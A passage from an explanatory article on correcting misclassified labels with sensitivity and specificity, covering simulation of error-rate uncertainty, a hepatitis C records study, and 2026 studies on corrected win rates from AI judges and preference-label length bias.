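1. Choose a distribution for sensitivity and one for specificity, based on expert reviews, earlier studies or a stated argument. If error rates may differ between two contexts, choose four distributions.
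2. Draw one value from each distribution and use these values for the whole repetition. Drawing new rates for every pair would average away the uncertainty about them.
3. Calculate the true share in each context with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If it falls below 0% or above 100%, record that the rates don't fit.
4. Use the true share and the error rates to calculate the probability that the longer response is really better, given each recorded label.
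5. Assign every pair a new label at random with that probability.
6. Estimate the reward difference from the new labels, adjusting for other features if necessary.
7. Add a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with the estimate's standard error, to account for the limited number of pairs.
8. Repeat thousands of times. Report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

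If sensitivity for the advice pairs is equally likely to be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and specificity anywhere from 50% to 80%, the median reward difference is 0.34, and the middle 95% of results run from −0.25 to 0.79 before step 7. Sampling error widens the range to about −0.3 to 0.9. In one draw out of six, the error rates imply that people prefer shorter advice.

These figures are based on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity vary independently, which may be wrong. If the developer is mainly unsure how careful the raters were, the two rates should rise and fall together. If the developer is mainly unsure how strongly raters favour length, a higher sensitivity should go with a lower specificity.

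| Relationship between the two rates | Middle 95% of reward differences, before sampling error |
|---|---|
| Independent | −0.25 to 0.79 |
| Rise and fall together exactly | 0.02 to 0.50 |
| Move in opposite directions exactly | −0.36 to 0.89 |

The median is 0.34 in all three cases, but the range excludes zero only if the rates rise together. For a suspected length bias, the assumption in the last row is more natural. Rates can also be correlated across contexts, for example because the same raters labelled both contexts. Ghoreishi and colleagues found that assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the error rates narrowed the intervals without otherwise changing the results.

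For a full reward model, step 6 would mean training a new model in every repetition. Thousands of runs would be too expensive, but a developer could choose a few combinations of error rates from the edges of the plausible range, train one model for each with a corrected loss, and compare the models' scores on the same test pairs.

### The hepatitis C records

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applied random draws to a clinic's records of hepatitis C. Of 3,773 patients, 77 had a diagnostic code for the infection, and chart reviews and follow-up confirmed it in 47. To find out how many cases the codes missed, the researchers used a later group of 341 patients who had no code but took a test when the clinic began offering it to everyone, and five tested positive.

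If the same proportion of the 3,696 patients without a code were infected, they would add about 54 cases to the 47 confirmed ones, for a prevalence of 2.7%. One thousand random draws gave a median of 2.6%, with a range of 1.3% to 4.8%. More than half of the estimated cases are therefore among patients without a code, and the evidence for them comes from five positive tests.

The simulation may have exaggerated one source of uncertainty. In the validation data, the chance that a coded patient was infected was 61%, with an interval of 51% to 73%, but in the simulation it ranged from 29% to 85%. Drawing the regression's two coefficients independently reproduces the wider range almost exactly. The coefficients are strongly correlated because the same five cases affect both, and drawing them jointly would give a range of about 50% to 71%.

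The researchers also allowed error rates to differ by race. According to the diagnostic codes, non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have hepatitis C. The correction reduced the ratio to 1.03, with a range of 0.59 to 1.86, because the codes appeared to miss a larger share of cases among White patients. But the researchers had enlarged the validation sample 100-fold to demonstrate the method, so the range leaves out most of the uncertainty about the error rates. The reported sensitivities imply that about two of the five missed cases were White. If only one had been White, the corrected ratio would be roughly twice as high.

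The researchers describe their analysis as a test of plausible scenarios, not a true correction. Discarding impossible results doesn't make the remaining ones equally likely, so they also weighted each result by how well its model fitted the data. For the comparison by race, the weighting only changed the median from 1.03 to 1.04.

### Corrected win rates from AI judges

Several 2026 studies test these corrections on AI judges. They estimate a model's accuracy or win rate instead of training a reward model, so researchers can compare the corrected estimate with one based on human labels.

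Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan–Gladen formula with an interval that allows for error in every estimated quantity. The variance of the corrected share p is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²,

where r is the recorded share among n items and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The numbers of checked items used to estimate specificity and sensitivity are m₀ and m₁. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

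A test of the method on Chatbot Arena votes used a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. For six models, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the win rate based on human votes 95% to 99% of the time.

For all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Arena, estimating the win rate from human labels alone would have given a smaller variance than using the same number of labels to correct the judge. Their formula implies that, for a win rate near 50%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85% for the corrected estimate to have the smaller variance, even with unlimited AI labels. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

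*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, the difference estimator described earlier. In large samples, the correction is provably less precise than the basic difference estimator for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. The tuned difference estimator is more precise still and matches the likelihood method.

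Their formulas apply to the example with 620 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose experts check another 200 pairs from the same dataset and find error rates of 95% and 71%, with each length being the correct choice half the time.

| Method | Standard error of the corrected share |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.5 points |
| The 200 expert labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Difference estimator | 3.2 points |
| Tuned difference estimator | 2.8 points |

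The Rogan–Gladen correction comes last because it uses the 200 checked pairs only to estimate error rates, not as direct evidence of how often the longer response should be preferred.

The gap was larger when Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors. The judges were weak, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46.

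| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often the interval contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| Difference estimator | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly more than 90% |
| Tuned difference estimator, likelihood and a related method | 0.27–0.30 | About 90% |

An interval 0.96 wide includes almost every possible win rate. The uncorrected estimates were worse in a different way, since in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true value. Even the best corrections may have added little, because the usual formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone.

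The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the checked items differ from the rest. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and half of a model's answers are correct. If only a quarter of the checked answers are correct, the difference estimator gives an accuracy of 40%, because the judge's average error is different in the checked set. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. The advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets.

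### Reusing error rates for another model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model would require fewer reference labels. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

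| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned difference estimator, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

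Sharing the error rates made the wrong answer more extreme. The formula subtracts the same false-positive rate from both models' scores, so that rate cancels out of the difference between them, leaving only the division by J. With Mistral Large as judge, J was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives −33. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, but the shared correction could not account for this.

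Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology they clearly did. In mathematics the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the models were almost tied. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that a shared correction is safe.

Developers who correct preference labels face the same risk if they reuse error rates measured before training changed the language model's responses.

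### Restricting error rates to a plausible range

A small validation subsample can at least rule out some error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to calculate a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate, then use the likelihood method to find the best-fitting estimate within those ranges. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the human labels and an initial assumption that all rates are equally likely.

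In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately in each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

The method reduces random variation but introduces some bias. If each range misses the true rate a quarter of the time, at least one of the two will miss about 44% of the time. A near miss does little harm when the alternative is a very noisy estimate, and the ranges narrow as human labels accumulate.

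Holding the error rates at assumed values is riskier. Shen and colleagues prove that if those values are wrong, the resulting bias remains no matter how large the dataset is. In the 620-pair example, if the developer assumes a specificity of 71% but the real figure is 80%, the corrected share will be 50% when it should be 56%.

### Whether analysts can choose their answer

An analyst can assume whatever error rates produce the desired result. In the first grid, the same 620 labels can support a true share of 40% or 80%, depending on the assumed error rates. Columbia Public Health acknowledges that other researchers may dispute the chosen distributions and that there is no agreed way to construct them. It cites the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who argued that a distribution is credible only if it has an explicit rationale and everyone concerned finds it plausible.

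Using the labels without correction gives the same answer as assuming that raters never make mistakes, so it doesn't avoid the problem. A published grid at least lets readers see how other assumptions would change the result. Someone who disputes the 620-pair analysis can focus on whether sensitivity could exceed specificity by 24 points.

Analysts have less freedom to choose when to correct a figure if they commit to a rule before seeing the results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes such a rule at Pinterest, where an AI model labels a daily sample of content. The company normally reports the uncorrected prevalence, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias relative to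 human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of what the model flags is acceptable.

A developer could similarly choose the ranges for sensitivity and specificity before counting how often longer responses win, or ask someone who hasn't seen the count to choose them. This prevents anyone from choosing ranges to suit the count, but the ranges can still be wrong.

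A modest number of expert reviews can then settle much of the dispute. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a specificity above 76% would mean that the longer response is better in more than half of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose experts review randomly chosen pairs until they find 50 where the shorter response is better, and raters chose the shorter response in 45 of them. The 95% interval for specificity would run from about 78% to 97%, which is above 76% and rules out the assumed 71%. If sensitivity is 95%, finding those 50 pairs would take about 130 reviews.
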